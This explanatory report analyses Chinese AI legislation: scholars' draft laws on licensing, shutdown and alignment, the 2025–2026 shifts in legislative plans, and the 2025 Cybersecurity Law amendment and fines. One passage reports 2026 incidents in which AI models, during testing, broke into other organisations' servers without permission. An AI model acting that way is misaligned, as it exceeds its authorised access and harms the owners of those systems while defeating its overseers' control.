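| Incident reporting | Providers report any security incident to the authorities (Art. 34) | Developers and providers report major incidents (Art. 43), or any incident if the AI is critical (Art. 56) |
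| Shutdown | Developers suspend or withdraw a product if they trace an unresolved risk to its development (Art. 34); the regulator may order suspension if it finds a significant risk or an incident (Art. 54) | Developers and providers of critical AI may interrupt operation when necessary (Art. 56); officials may suspend a business for serious violations (Art. 82) |
| Human control | People can intervene or take over at any time while listed AI operates automatically (Art. 50) | Critical AI comes with the means for users to supervise it (Art. 55) |
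| Value alignment | No specific duty | Developers of general AI use value alignment and report regular safety assessments (Art. 77) |

The testing clauses are broad but vague. Neither text mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon. Article 42 of the Scholars' Draft requires an assessment to cover bias and discrimination, the public interest, individual rights, security risks, ethics review and the adequacy of safeguards. A company could test for weapons-related abilities under the heading of security risks, but it could also comply without doing so. The company may do the assessment itself, and no result would automatically prevent a release. Officials would have a chance to refuse one only through the Model Law's licence.

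The Model Law is stricter about shutdown than the Scholars' Draft. It requires developers to suspend or withdraw a product in specified circumstances, while the Scholars' Draft only permits them to interrupt its operation. Version 1.0 of the Model Law also requires, as a general principle in Article 4, that humans be able to supervise and control AI continuously, but it sets no fine for violating that article.

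Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft is the clause closest to current research on AI safety. It requires developers of 通用人工智能 to carry out value alignment, which means shaping a model to act in accordance with human intentions and values. The Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, which would cover today's large language models as well as future systems. The alignment duty starts with development rather than release. Developers must also carry out safety assessments that take account of the system's capabilities. The clause sets no standard for adequate alignment and no schedule for the assessments.

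Version 3.0 of the Model Law adds ethics review throughout a system's life and protection for whistleblowers, according to the summary by Zhou and colleagues. Both could help with frontier risk. Whistleblower protection matters because a developer's staff may know about a dangerous capability long before any official does.

### A developer that releases its weights

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model and posts its weights online for anyone to download for free. The model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, and criminals use a copy to shut down several hospitals.

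The Model Law's effect would depend mostly on the negative list. If the regulator had listed models of this kind, the company would have needed a licence before it began development. This would be awkward because the application must include a safety assessment, and at that stage the company could assess only its plans and its earlier models. The regulator would also have to define the listed class by something it could observe in advance, such as planned computing power. If the regulator had not listed such models, the company could train and release this one without permission. It would have to test the weights before posting them and file its paperwork afterwards.

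Under the Scholars' Draft, the company would probably argue that the law did not apply at all, because the weights are free and the company calls the model open source. The draft does not define the "free and open-source AI" it exempts, so officials could dispute the claim if the company kept its training data and code secret or restricted commercial use. They could also argue that the exemption begins only when the weights are public, in which case Article 77 would apply during training. The company might reply that training was exempt as scientific research.

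Article 90 adds to the uncertainty by exempting open-source foundation models from shared liability, which would be unnecessary if the law did not apply to any of them. The drafters may have meant open-source models that are not free, but they do not explain the exemption.

| Stage | Model Law 1.0, model on the negative list | Model Law 1.0, model not on the list | Scholars' Draft, if the open-source exemption does not apply |
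|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licence, with safety assessment and emergency procedures; outside supervisory body | No licence; risk management and outside supervisory body | No licence; value alignment and regular safety assessments from the development stage |
| Before release | Licence to provide the model; security testing; a new application if the risks have changed | Security testing; filing within 10 working days after release | Risk assessment by the company or a third party; no approval |
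| After an incident | Immediate remedy and report; withdrawal if the fault arose in development; possible loss of licence | Immediate remedy and report; withdrawal if the fault arose in development; regulator may order suspension | Immediate action; report if the incident is major or the model is critical AI |

If the exemption in the Scholars' Draft did apply, the company would have no duties under the law at any of these stages.

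The duties in the bottom row would achieve little in this case. Neither text defines a security incident, so the company might argue that a crime committed with someone else's copy of its model was not an incident in its own product. Even if it cooperated, it could remove the weights only from its own website and could not delete, repair or switch off the copies that others had downloaded. The power to take over a listed system would not help with copies running on criminals' computers either. Only the clauses that apply before release could prevent the attack, and the licence is the only one of these that lets an official stop the release.

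The hospitals could sue the company under version 1.0, and the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. From version 2.0 on, the company might escape liability because the model was free and open. The drafters have therefore relaxed the Model Law for the kind of release that is hardest to reverse, although the licence requirement remains.

### Criticism and the drafters' replies

Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, identify five faults in Chinese AI lawmaking in general: unclear aims, an incomplete structure, no clear regulator, inflexible methods and gaps in jurisdiction. The scholars' drafts address some of these. For example, both full texts cover activity abroad that affects China, and the Model Law names a regulator.

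Xu and Zhang also recommend an explicit minimum level of safety, so that an ever-wider idea of security does not hold back industry. Neither full text specifies a capability or test result that would rule out a release. As a result, developers cannot tell which models are safe to release, and the public has no guarantee that officials would stop a dangerous one.

*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a law organised around a list of risks treats AI as a single thing and lets anxiety drive regulation. According to the essay, risks vary with a technology's stage of development, abilities and setting, and many come from a mismatch between a system's power and its intelligence, so the law should match systems to the tasks they are fit for. The objection applies most directly to the Model Law. The regulator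 could answer much of it by defining entries on the negative list by capability and use, which Article 23 permits but does not require.

The drafters reply that safety and development do not conflict. In joint essays from 2024, scholars from both groups present the two as equal aims of an AI law, arguing that safe development allows AI to benefit society. This principle does not show how much a licence would slow a particular company down. The journal's editors noted that most scholars by then favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

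Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who helped to write the Model Law, offer a more practical answer in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. They cite self-driving cars and financial AI, where regulators began with local pilot projects and used the results to develop national standards. Both full texts provide for supervised trials of this kind, in which companies may get some relief from liability. The method works best where failures stay local and regulators can correct them. It is much less suited to open-weight models, because even a small trial release can put permanent copies into circulation.

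The Zhejiang draft is partly a response to complaints from industry. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said it addressed duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized companies. The draft is presumably aimed at ordinary products, but the Model Law's licence is also a procedure before launch, and the one that could do the most to reduce frontier risk. A law that cut such procedures would lose that benefit unless it cut them only for less capable systems.

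Both full texts also rely heavily on companies to test their own models. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), Zhou Hui argues that foundation-model companies are essential to safety because they can find, assess and reduce the risks in their own models. But Zhou acknowledges that their governance bodies lack authority and are unrepresentative, their ethical rules are too abstract, and the companies have too little computing power for testing and tend to favour their own interests. Zhou's remedy is to combine outside pressure with incentives and help for companies to improve their testing. The Model Law's outside supervisory body would supply some of that pressure, but the company would set it up, and Article 43 gives the body no express power to stop a release.

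## Why was a single law set aside in 2025 and taken up again in 2026?

The State Council is not known to have given a reason for dropping the AI law from its 2025 plan. Officials said more about AI legislation in 2026, but they described its goals, not why they had changed course. Scholars, lawyers and journalists have suggested several reasons for the 2025 decision, and some fit the government's actions a year later much better than others.

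### A wider programme or a stalled law?

Zhang Linghan defended the change in Legal Daily two weeks after the 2025 plan came out, in the commentary that Geopolitechs translated. Zhang argued that the government had widened its programme without demoting the law. In Zhang's view, AI affects so many technologies and industries that a general law needs more specific ones alongside it, and the new wording allowed for all of them. Zhang added that a bill can pass under a new name, as the laws on family education and noise pollution did.

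The State Council could have widened the programme by adding the broader sentence and still kept the AI law on its list, which weakens this argument. Zhang also had a personal interest in the matter, having helped write the Scholars' Draft.

Others saw a setback for the law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a consultancy briefing published the day after the plan, concluded that the law had not moved up the government's list of priorities. In October, Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) called the law "stalled" and described a strategic shift towards a more flexible, sector-specific framework.

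### How far had the drafting got?

The best evidence that the law was not ready comes from the legislature's committees, which report each year on bills proposed by deputies. Changhao Wei (2025) reviewed the reports for 2024 in *February 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter. They show that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work on an AI law but had drawn up only a "framework draft" a year and a half after the law first appeared on a plan. By comparison, the environment ministry had a complete draft of a climate law, and the Ministry of Public Security was preparing a draft on detention centres for the State Council to review. Changhao Wei (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of the AI law in the next year's reports.

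The legislature had also sounded cautious before the 2025 plan appeared. In its March work report, it promised more research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data (Cao, 2025, *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*).

Zhang Yanlai, director of a Zhejiang law firm, thought China was not yet ready for a comprehensive law and that adding AI clauses to existing laws was more practical. This comes from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's report, so the wording may not be exact.

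The Cybersecurity Law amendment of October 2025 is an example of that approach, but it was probably not the reason for dropping the AI law in May. The first draft, which reached the legislature in September, did not mention AI. The AI article was added after lawmakers and members of the public asked for it. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the aim was to address the new challenges that AI creates online and to promote its orderly development (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). This aim does not explain why the AI law was dropped. In December, MLex reported that the internet authorities were considering temporary AI rules while the full law was on hold (*China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation*, 2025).

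In 2025, deputies also proposed a law on the low-altitude economy, and the response shows how officials turn down a law they consider premature. The regulators agreed in principle, but replied that the industry was still at a critical stage of transition and that no other country had mature experience to learn from. They preferred to address urgent needs through various kinds of legislation, including lower-level regulations. Changhao Wei took this to mean that they thought it too early for a comprehensive statute. Yet within months, the Ministry of Justice was promising to accelerate research on legislation for both AI and the low-altitude economy.

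### Competition with the United States and the European example

MLex (2025) linked the legislature's caution in March 2025 to industry calls for growth and to rivalry with the United States. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, had already argued that China was strategically lenient towards its AI firms. She thought this might give them a short-term advantage over American and European competitors, but that slow regulation could lead to accidents and even disasters.

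American politics made a strict law less attractive. Geopolitechs noted in June 2025 that some US companies were citing China's lack of a national AI law as a reason not to regulate strictly at home, and that Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. If the moratorium had passed, a strict Chinese law would have widened the regulatory gap between Chinese and American companies.

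But China was not lenient in general. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have to follow more regulations than their global competitors, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). In that article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that the Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection, while California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that escapes human control or kills many people. The Chinese government kept adding duties in 2025, including the labelling rules that took effect in September. It was therefore still willing to regulate, though a wish to protect industry could explain any reluctance to create new kinds of obligation, such as the Model AI Law's licence.

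The EU's AI Act is often part of the same argument. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that AI develops too quickly for rushed legislation to keep up, and notes that the EU adopted the world's strictest requirements on training data and then proposed in 2025 to relax some of its rules. The European Commission made that proposal in November, six months after the State Council had dropped the AI law, but earlier complaints about the Act's costs may have had some influence on the decision.

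Not everyone in China saw the EU as a warning. In 2025, Quan Heng and other NPC deputies proposed four risk classes, from prohibited practices down to low-risk systems, that closely resemble the EU's. Geopolitechs nevertheless expected China to choose something between a full law on the European model and the existing patchwork of rules.

### Did the agencies disagree?

A dispute among agencies could also have delayed the law, but the evidence is circumstantial. Many agencies have a stake in AI. For a related law on the digital economy, an NPC committee formed a drafting team with 18 other bodies, including the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Data Administration. Responsibility for the AI law may also have shifted, since the science ministry was leading the drafting at the end of 2024 but the Ministry of Justice and the NDRC made the main public statements in 2026.

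The committee reports record no such dispute over AI, although they often do record disagreements. For example, the agriculture and finance ministries thought the time was right for a proposed agricultural insurance law, but the financial regulator did not. The passage on the AI law is short, so the lack of a recorded dispute is only slight evidence that the agencies agreed.

### Zhi Zhenfeng's case for regulating by sector first

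Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin gave a fuller argument about timing when Legal Daily interviewed them in July 2026. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, merges their answers, so both seem to argue for starting with regulation by sector, but only Zhi does so in the Chinese text.

Zhi starts from the laws China already has. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide a general framework, the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information add more specific rules, and departmental rules deal with new problems such as generative AI. China should keep making laws where the need is urgent or the subject is well understood, and write a unified AI law when conditions allow. Zhi gives three reasons:

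1. Small, fast and flexible rules (小快灵) have worked well against practical problems, and China has plenty of experience with them.
2. AI has very different uses and risks in different industries. Rules for one field can be precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as a set of empty principles.
3. Court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes give national lawmakers examples to learn from before they write a general law.

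Dai also values the experience China's regulators gained from supervising social media, online games and e-commerce. They developed reusable tools, which Dai thinks suit a technology that changes quickly. Dai wants legislation to set minimum safety requirements, give companies clear ways to comply, and leave them some room for trial and error beyond those requirements. Dai wants social protections to accompany it so that the public continues to trust AI, and does not say that a general law should wait.

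Zhi's account describes the rules of 2023 to 2025 fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) already described China's targeted rules as groundwork for a comprehensive law in the years ahead. But the government did not originally plan to follow the sequence Zhi describes. The State Council put an AI law on its plan in June 2023, two months before the generative AI measures took effect, when it had little experience of regulating such services.

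Since the interview, officials have worked on several of the gaps Zhi wanted to fill first. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its guidance on liability, and China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) reported plans to refine intellectual property rules so that developers secure ownership while still building their software. On 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft policy on data for AI, which would extend the data property rights system to AI, according to the law firm Kangxin.

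But the NDRC is not waiting for this work to finish. In November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, promised general legislation and more specific laws at the same time, Caixin reported. Wang said the government would sum up China's experience of governing AI, which is close to Zhi's third reason. Officials seem to accept Zhi's method but not necessarily a delay of several years.

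Other specialists disagree about the sequence. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), a survey of legal opinion, cites the Collingridge dilemma: a new technology is easy to steer but its risks are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, control is very expensive. Waiting for court cases runs into this problem, since cases normally follow harm. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University would still rely mainly on repeatedly amending existing laws. Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law thinks that a unified law is unsuited to such rapid development but that scattered laws cannot manage the risks systematically, and wants a coordinated set of laws. Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy, thinks comprehensive legislation is necessary in the long run.

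### How the explanations compare with the 2026 plan

In its 2026 plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation", which allows a partial test of Zhi's argument. Because Zhi spoke after the plan came out, the last row checks only whether the plan fits the argument and can't show that Zhi predicted it.

| Suggested reason for the 2025 change | What one would expect in the 2026 plan | Result |
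|---|---|---|
| The government was widening the programme | A general law, with others on AI's elements and uses | Largely correct, though the plan names no AI bill |
| The law was not ready | No AI bill in the lists, and a promise of further study | Correct about the lists, but the plan promises faster legislation |
| A law would burden industry in the race with the US | No comprehensive legislation, or legislation meant to help industry | Wrong on the first, partly right on the second |
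| The EU's experience was discouraging | No comprehensive legislation, especially after the EU's retreat | Wrong, unless China only wanted to avoid the EU's model |
| The agencies disagreed | No AI bill and no drafting agency | Correct, but slow drafting would look the same |
| Sector rules should come first | Specific rules now and a general law later | Half correct, since the plan promises both |

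Zhang Linghan's explanation is the strongest, because the 2026 plan closely matches the structure Zhang had described. It is also compatible with the bill not being ready. Officials who had only a framework draft after two years on the plan may have decided to stop listing the bill and rethink the whole programme. This is the most likely account of 2025, with concern for industry as a secondary reason. On this view, the law lost its place on the plan, but the government had not given up on general AI legislation.

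### What officials said about the return in 2026

Officials most often connected the legislation with innovation and the new five-year plan. In March, Justice Minister He Rong said work on AI and the low-altitude economy was meant to foster innovation through a better legal framework while guarding against risks, according to Xinhua. In May, Vice Minister Wu Zeng described the ministry's legislative work as a legal foundation for the 2026–2030 plan and listed AI under the promotion of science and technology, UDN reported.

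The timing supports this connection. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the five-year plan that called for better AI laws, regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026). The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the draft plan of March 2026 repeated the call to refine AI regulations but gave no details. The recommendations came about seven months before the State Council promised to accelerate legislation. They help explain why AI law became more urgent, but they do not call for a single statute.

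In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, also called for progress on AI legislation in a Legal Daily article. MLex (2025) said the article had revived the debate.

By July, the NDRC was discussing risks in more detail. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the AI law and offer a distinctively Chinese approach to AI governance, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Jiang also called for systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies, and for action on AI's effects on the economy, employment and income distribution. In November, Wang Ruomeng added that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The government would monitor the effect on jobs and provide social protection for workers, the South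 Korean broadcaster SBS reported.

### Models, incidents, jobs and compliance costs

Analysts have offered fuller explanations of the timing than officials have. According to SBS, Bloomberg saw the November announcement as an attempt at balance by a government aware that AI might escape control or help with cyberattacks. SBS added that Beijing was probably also worried about large-scale social disruption.

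A commentary from the Chinese media group Phoenix, *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), attributes the timing to a series of incidents abroad in 2026. In one, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems, using weak passwords and other methods. These incidents show that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can act without permission. They may well have influenced Wang's remarks about disclosure. But they cannot explain the Party's recommendations of October 2025, which came before them, and neither Jiang nor Wang is reported to have cited them as a reason for the law.

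Better Chinese models could have made officials more willing to regulate. According to IT Home, Jiang said at the July briefing that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open models with around a trillion parameters and that downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into alternating periods of growth and control. After a crackdown on technology companies, the government loosened restrictions in 2022 to help the economy, and DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025 opened a new period in which China could compete at the frontier. If officials regulate more when they feel less need to catch up, the breakthrough should have made legislation more likely. But the State Council dropped the AI law only a few months later. Confidence in Chinese models may still have made a law easier to accept by 2026.

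Concern about jobs more plausibly influenced the later statements, because Jiang and Wang both raised it. He Rong and Wu Zeng are not reported to have mentioned jobs in the spring, and the State Council's sentence on comprehensive legislation does not mention employment. That concern may have grown during the year and added to the urgency after the May plan.

Companies have their own reason to want a general law, because their existing duties overlap. The Zhejiang draft of October tried to reduce this overlap. A general law could merge some of these duties, but it could equally add new ones. In November, Wang promised transition periods and guidance to reduce the burden, along with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for individual industries. This suggests that the NDRC expects new costs for companies and wants to limit them.

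## What did the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendment change for AI?

In October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI and supervising its risks but gives companies no new duties. *Key updates on the amended cybersecurity law of China*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the article as the first clause in a Chinese statute devoted to AI. The amendment also raised the fines for poor network security and for failing to remove illegal content, and these fines apply to AI companies.

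### A law about networks

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017. It is mainly about keeping networks running and protecting the data on them, but it also has rules on products, personal information and illegal content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the amended text, defines a "network operator" as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That definition covers a company that offers a chatbot online and a laboratory that trains models on its own computing cluster.

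Operators must put someone in charge of cybersecurity, guard against intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. They must also have an emergency plan, deal promptly with vulnerabilities and report incidents. How much protection a network needs depends on a five-level ranking of the harm a successful attack would do. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind energy, transport and finance, have stricter duties, including a yearly security test.

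### From the 2022 draft to the vote

The amendment began as an effort to raise fines. The Cybersecurity Law capped them at 1 million yuan, far below the limits in two statutes passed in 2021. Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) lists maximums of 10 million yuan under the Data Security Law, and 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law. In September 2022 the CAC proposed matching the higher of the two. Duan, Cai and Jin noted that its draft would also have let officials ban the individuals responsible from management and key cybersecurity posts. The government never adopted that draft, and in March 2025 the CAC published a milder one with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan.

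The bill that reached the legislature in September closely followed the March draft, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025). NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a legislative history, lists the main drafters as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the CAC's Party name) and the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. The Council of Chairpersons submitted the bill, rather than the State Council, which had been preparing the AI law.

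The amendment's first reading began on 8 September. Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) described a bill about liability and consistency with other statutes, and did not mention AI. Public comment ran from 12 September to 11 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress opened public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)*. It drew 162 opinions, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025).

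The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the AI article in a report of 24 October, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Lawmakers, local authorities and members of the public had asked for such an article, both to support innovation and to prevent risks. The Standing Committee adopted the amendment at its second reading on 28 October, about seven weeks after the first, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

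The wording changed a little in the last four days, but not in a way that affects what anyone has to do. The committee had wanted the state to "innovate and enhance" AI safety supervision. The final text has only "strengthen", and it adds the application of AI to what the state will promote.

### The "small incision"

Wang Xiang, the legislature's spokesman, called the method of amendment a "small incision" (小切口), according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). Lawmakers using this method change only the articles that bear on a limited problem. Wang used the phrase for the changes to penalties and mentioned AI separately, but A&O Shearman's *Key Amendments To China's Cybersecurity Law* (2025) applies it to the whole amendment. The Standing Committee made 14 changes and added four articles, but it also merged some of the old ones, so the law grew only from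 79 articles to 80.

Amending an existing law is fast, whereas the original Cybersecurity Law needed three readings between June 2015 and November 2016. But a new article has to fit the law it joins. The Cybersecurity Law defines networks, network operators and network data, and the amendment added no definition of AI, a model or a developer. A licensing system like the one in the Model AI Law would need all three definitions, and it would fit poorly in a law organised around networks.

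### What does Article 20 require?

Both paragraphs of Article 20 describe what "the state" supports, improves or promotes. The last row of the table covers the second paragraph.

| What the state undertakes | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|
| Support basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms | Who gets the support, how much, and from which budget |
| Build infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power | Which agency builds it and who may use it |
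| Improve ethical norms for AI | Whether the norms bind companies and who checks |
| Strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision | Which models and risks, who tests them, and what happens after a bad result |
| Promote the application and healthy development of AI | What counts as healthy |
| Support new ways of managing cybersecurity, and the use of AI to protect networks | Who should adopt the new tools |

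None of these clauses names an agency, sets a deadline or requires a company to do anything. The law's chapter on penalties lists punishable breaches by article and does not include Article 20, so neither a ministry that did nothing about AI risk nor a developer that never tested a model would face a penalty under it.

Other articles of the law are more specific than Article 20. Article 17 requires the State Council and provincial governments to invest more in cybersecurity. Article 25 requires the CAC and other departments to publish catalogues of the equipment that needs security certification, and under Article 33 the State Council defines critical information infrastructure. Article 20 could have similarly required the CAC to list the models that need a risk assessment, but it does not. The omission was probably deliberate, since Wang had described the article in advance as a provision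 of principle (原则性规定).

The clauses on research and infrastructure mostly restate existing policy. A&O Shearman noted that they are consistent with the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The ethics clause also followed existing practice, as ministries had issued ethics review measures two years earlier.

The second paragraph of Article 20 adapts a sentence from the 2016 law. The earlier text, reproduced in Chinese below DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, already committed the state to supporting new ways of managing cybersecurity and using new network technologies to improve protection. Lawmakers moved that sentence and added a reference to AI. The paragraph concerns AI as a tool for defending networks, such as software that detects intruders, and has little to do with making AI itself safe.

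The clause on risk monitoring, assessment and supervision matters most for frontier risk. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so CSET's translation has "security supervision" while Geopolitechs has "safety supervision". "Security", the narrower meaning, is the more natural reading in a cybersecurity statute. But the clause is about AI's risks in general, and a regulator could plausibly apply it to a model that helps people make weapons. The regulator would still need another rule to require a company to run any tests.

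### Is Article 20 a legal foothold?

Some lawyers expect such rules to follow. Zhang Yanlai, the lawyer who thought China was not ready for a comprehensive AI law, saw the article as a legal foundation for later AI safety regulations, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's report. Reed Smith (2025), another law firm, wrote that the amendment raised AI governance from regulation to legislation.

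This argument has some force, because an agency cannot add to companies' obligations without a basis in higher law. If the CAC wanted developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before anyone outside the company used them, it could now cite Article 20, which commits the state to strengthening the assessment of AI risks. A developer might reply that the article describes a task for the state and does not authorise new duties for companies. Even if the CAC won that argument, the law attaches no penalty to Article 20, so a departmental rule based on it alone could impose only a small, capped fine.

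The agencies had also regulated AI for years without Article 20. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, treats China's AI rules since 2022 as departmental rules and other documents issued under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The CAC regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI before any of those laws had an article on AI.

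The CAC had an early opportunity to use the new article in its rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion chatbots. It published a draft on 27 December 2025, a few days before the amendment took effect, and took comments until late January. The draft names five statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law, and three administrative regulations as its legal basis, but it doesn't cite a specific article of the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC issued the final measures in 2026, according to Han Kun.

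No rule issued in 2026 is known to cite Article 20 by number. This is weak evidence that regulators have ignored it, because a rule that cites the whole law also draws on Article 20. But citing the whole law doesn't show that Article 20 had any influence, since the CAC could have listed the same eight laws and regulations if the article didn't exist.

Other early readings were less favorable. Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime* (2025), from the law firm Covington, found that the AI provision signals intent but has no detailed proposals or means of implementation. Hogan Lovells called it high-level but expected more detailed rules for individual sectors. Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reported that Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, wanted legislation to ensure that AI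 technologies meet security standards, with forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring. Article 20 mentions assessment and monitoring but does not require anyone to undergo them.

Zhang Linghan, who helped write the Scholars' Draft, gave a more favorable account in *构建多方协同治理格局 合力共筑网络安全屏障*, a commentary on putting the law into practice. In Zhang's view, the first article dedicated to AI safety and development makes clear that the law takes both seriously and approaches AI by managing risk. This describes the text fairly, but concerns the law's position more than its effects.

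So far, Article 20 appears to be mainly symbolic. It makes AI safety supervision a task of the state by law, but there is no sign yet that any regulator has used the article to do something it could not do before. That could change if lawmakers later passed a small, targeted amendment to the article that named an agency and a duty.

### Higher fines for network operators

The new penalties affect AI companies more directly. Under the old law, officials could fine an ordinary network operator for poor protection only if it refused to correct the problem or had caused harm. They can now fine it straight away, and Article 61 adds two higher tiers of fines for serious consequences. All amounts in the table are in yuan.

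| Failure to protect a network | Ordinary operator, old law | Ordinary operator, amended law | Individuals responsible, amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal to correct and no harm | Order to correct and a warning | The same, and possibly 10,000–50,000 | No fine specified |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 10,000–100,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 10,000–100,000 | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
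| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 10,000–100,000 | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

The old law fined directly responsible managers 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The amended law also covers other directly responsible staff, so an engineer could be fined. For operators of critical information infrastructure, the maximum fine has risen from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million).

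Law firms disagree about the most an ordinary company could pay for such a failure. Reed Smith gives 500,000 yuan, which leaves out the two new tiers. DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025) gives 2 million. A&O Shearman gives 10 million, which the law's text supports in principle, because the two highest tiers apply to ordinary operators as well as those running critical infrastructure, and the loss of infrastructure is only an example of an exceptionally severe consequence. But the example suggests what lawmakers had in mind, so 2 million is probably the more realistic limit for a company with no part in critical infrastructure.

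The maximum fine for failing to deal with illegal content rose just as steeply, from 500,000 yuan to 10 million. In the most serious cases, officials must also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. The first draft said they "may" do so, but the Constitution and Law Committee removed the word. Part of the duty to deal with illegal content concerns information that users publish, so it applies more clearly to a platform that hosts AI-generated videos than to a chatbot's private replies. An AI company could also break the law by ignoring an official order to stop transmitting prohibited content.

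Companies that provide network products and services have separate duties to fix any security defect or vulnerability they discover at once, tell users and report it. The basic fine for failing to do so is still 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, but the two highest tiers now apply if the consequences are serious enough. A new article penalises the sale of key network equipment and specialised cybersecurity products without the required certification. It sets fines of up to five times the illegal gains and, in serious cases, allows officials to revoke a business licence. The article does not cover most AI models, but it might cover an AI company that sells a specialised security product.

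The amendment also refers officials to the grounds for leniency in the Administrative Penalty Law. According to Reed Smith, these include voluntarily removing the harm, admitting a violation the authorities do not yet know about, and cooperating with an investigation. A first, minor violation may go unpunished if the company corrects it promptly. In the People's Daily report *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), a CAC official described this leniency as part of making the punishment fit the violation.

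The amended law covers more activity abroad. The old text covered foreigners who attacked or otherwise endangered China's critical information infrastructure and caused serious consequences. Article 77 now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and lets the police and other departments freeze assets if the consequences are severe. Hogan Lovells points out that companies outside China still do not have the same duties as companies inside it. A foreign developer that used an AI agent to break into Chinese servers would clearly be covered. It is less clear what would happen if the agent did so without instructions, because the article does not deal with autonomous systems.

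### An AI provider that leaks its users' data

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and stores 3 million users' conversations in a database without encryption or proper protection. An intruder copies all the conversations.

Before the amendment, the fine for failing to protect a network was 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the failure leads to a large data leak, the fine is now 500,000 to 2 million yuan, and officials can raise it to as much as 10 million yuan if they judge the consequences exceptionally severe. Below that level of severity, the managers and staff directly responsible are each fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. The penalties are much the same however the intruder got in. In *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, the commentator Fang Yu describes large data leaks as a new ground of liability and notes that lawmakers applied the same penalties to leaks caused by malicious programs, defects and vulnerabilities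 in a product.

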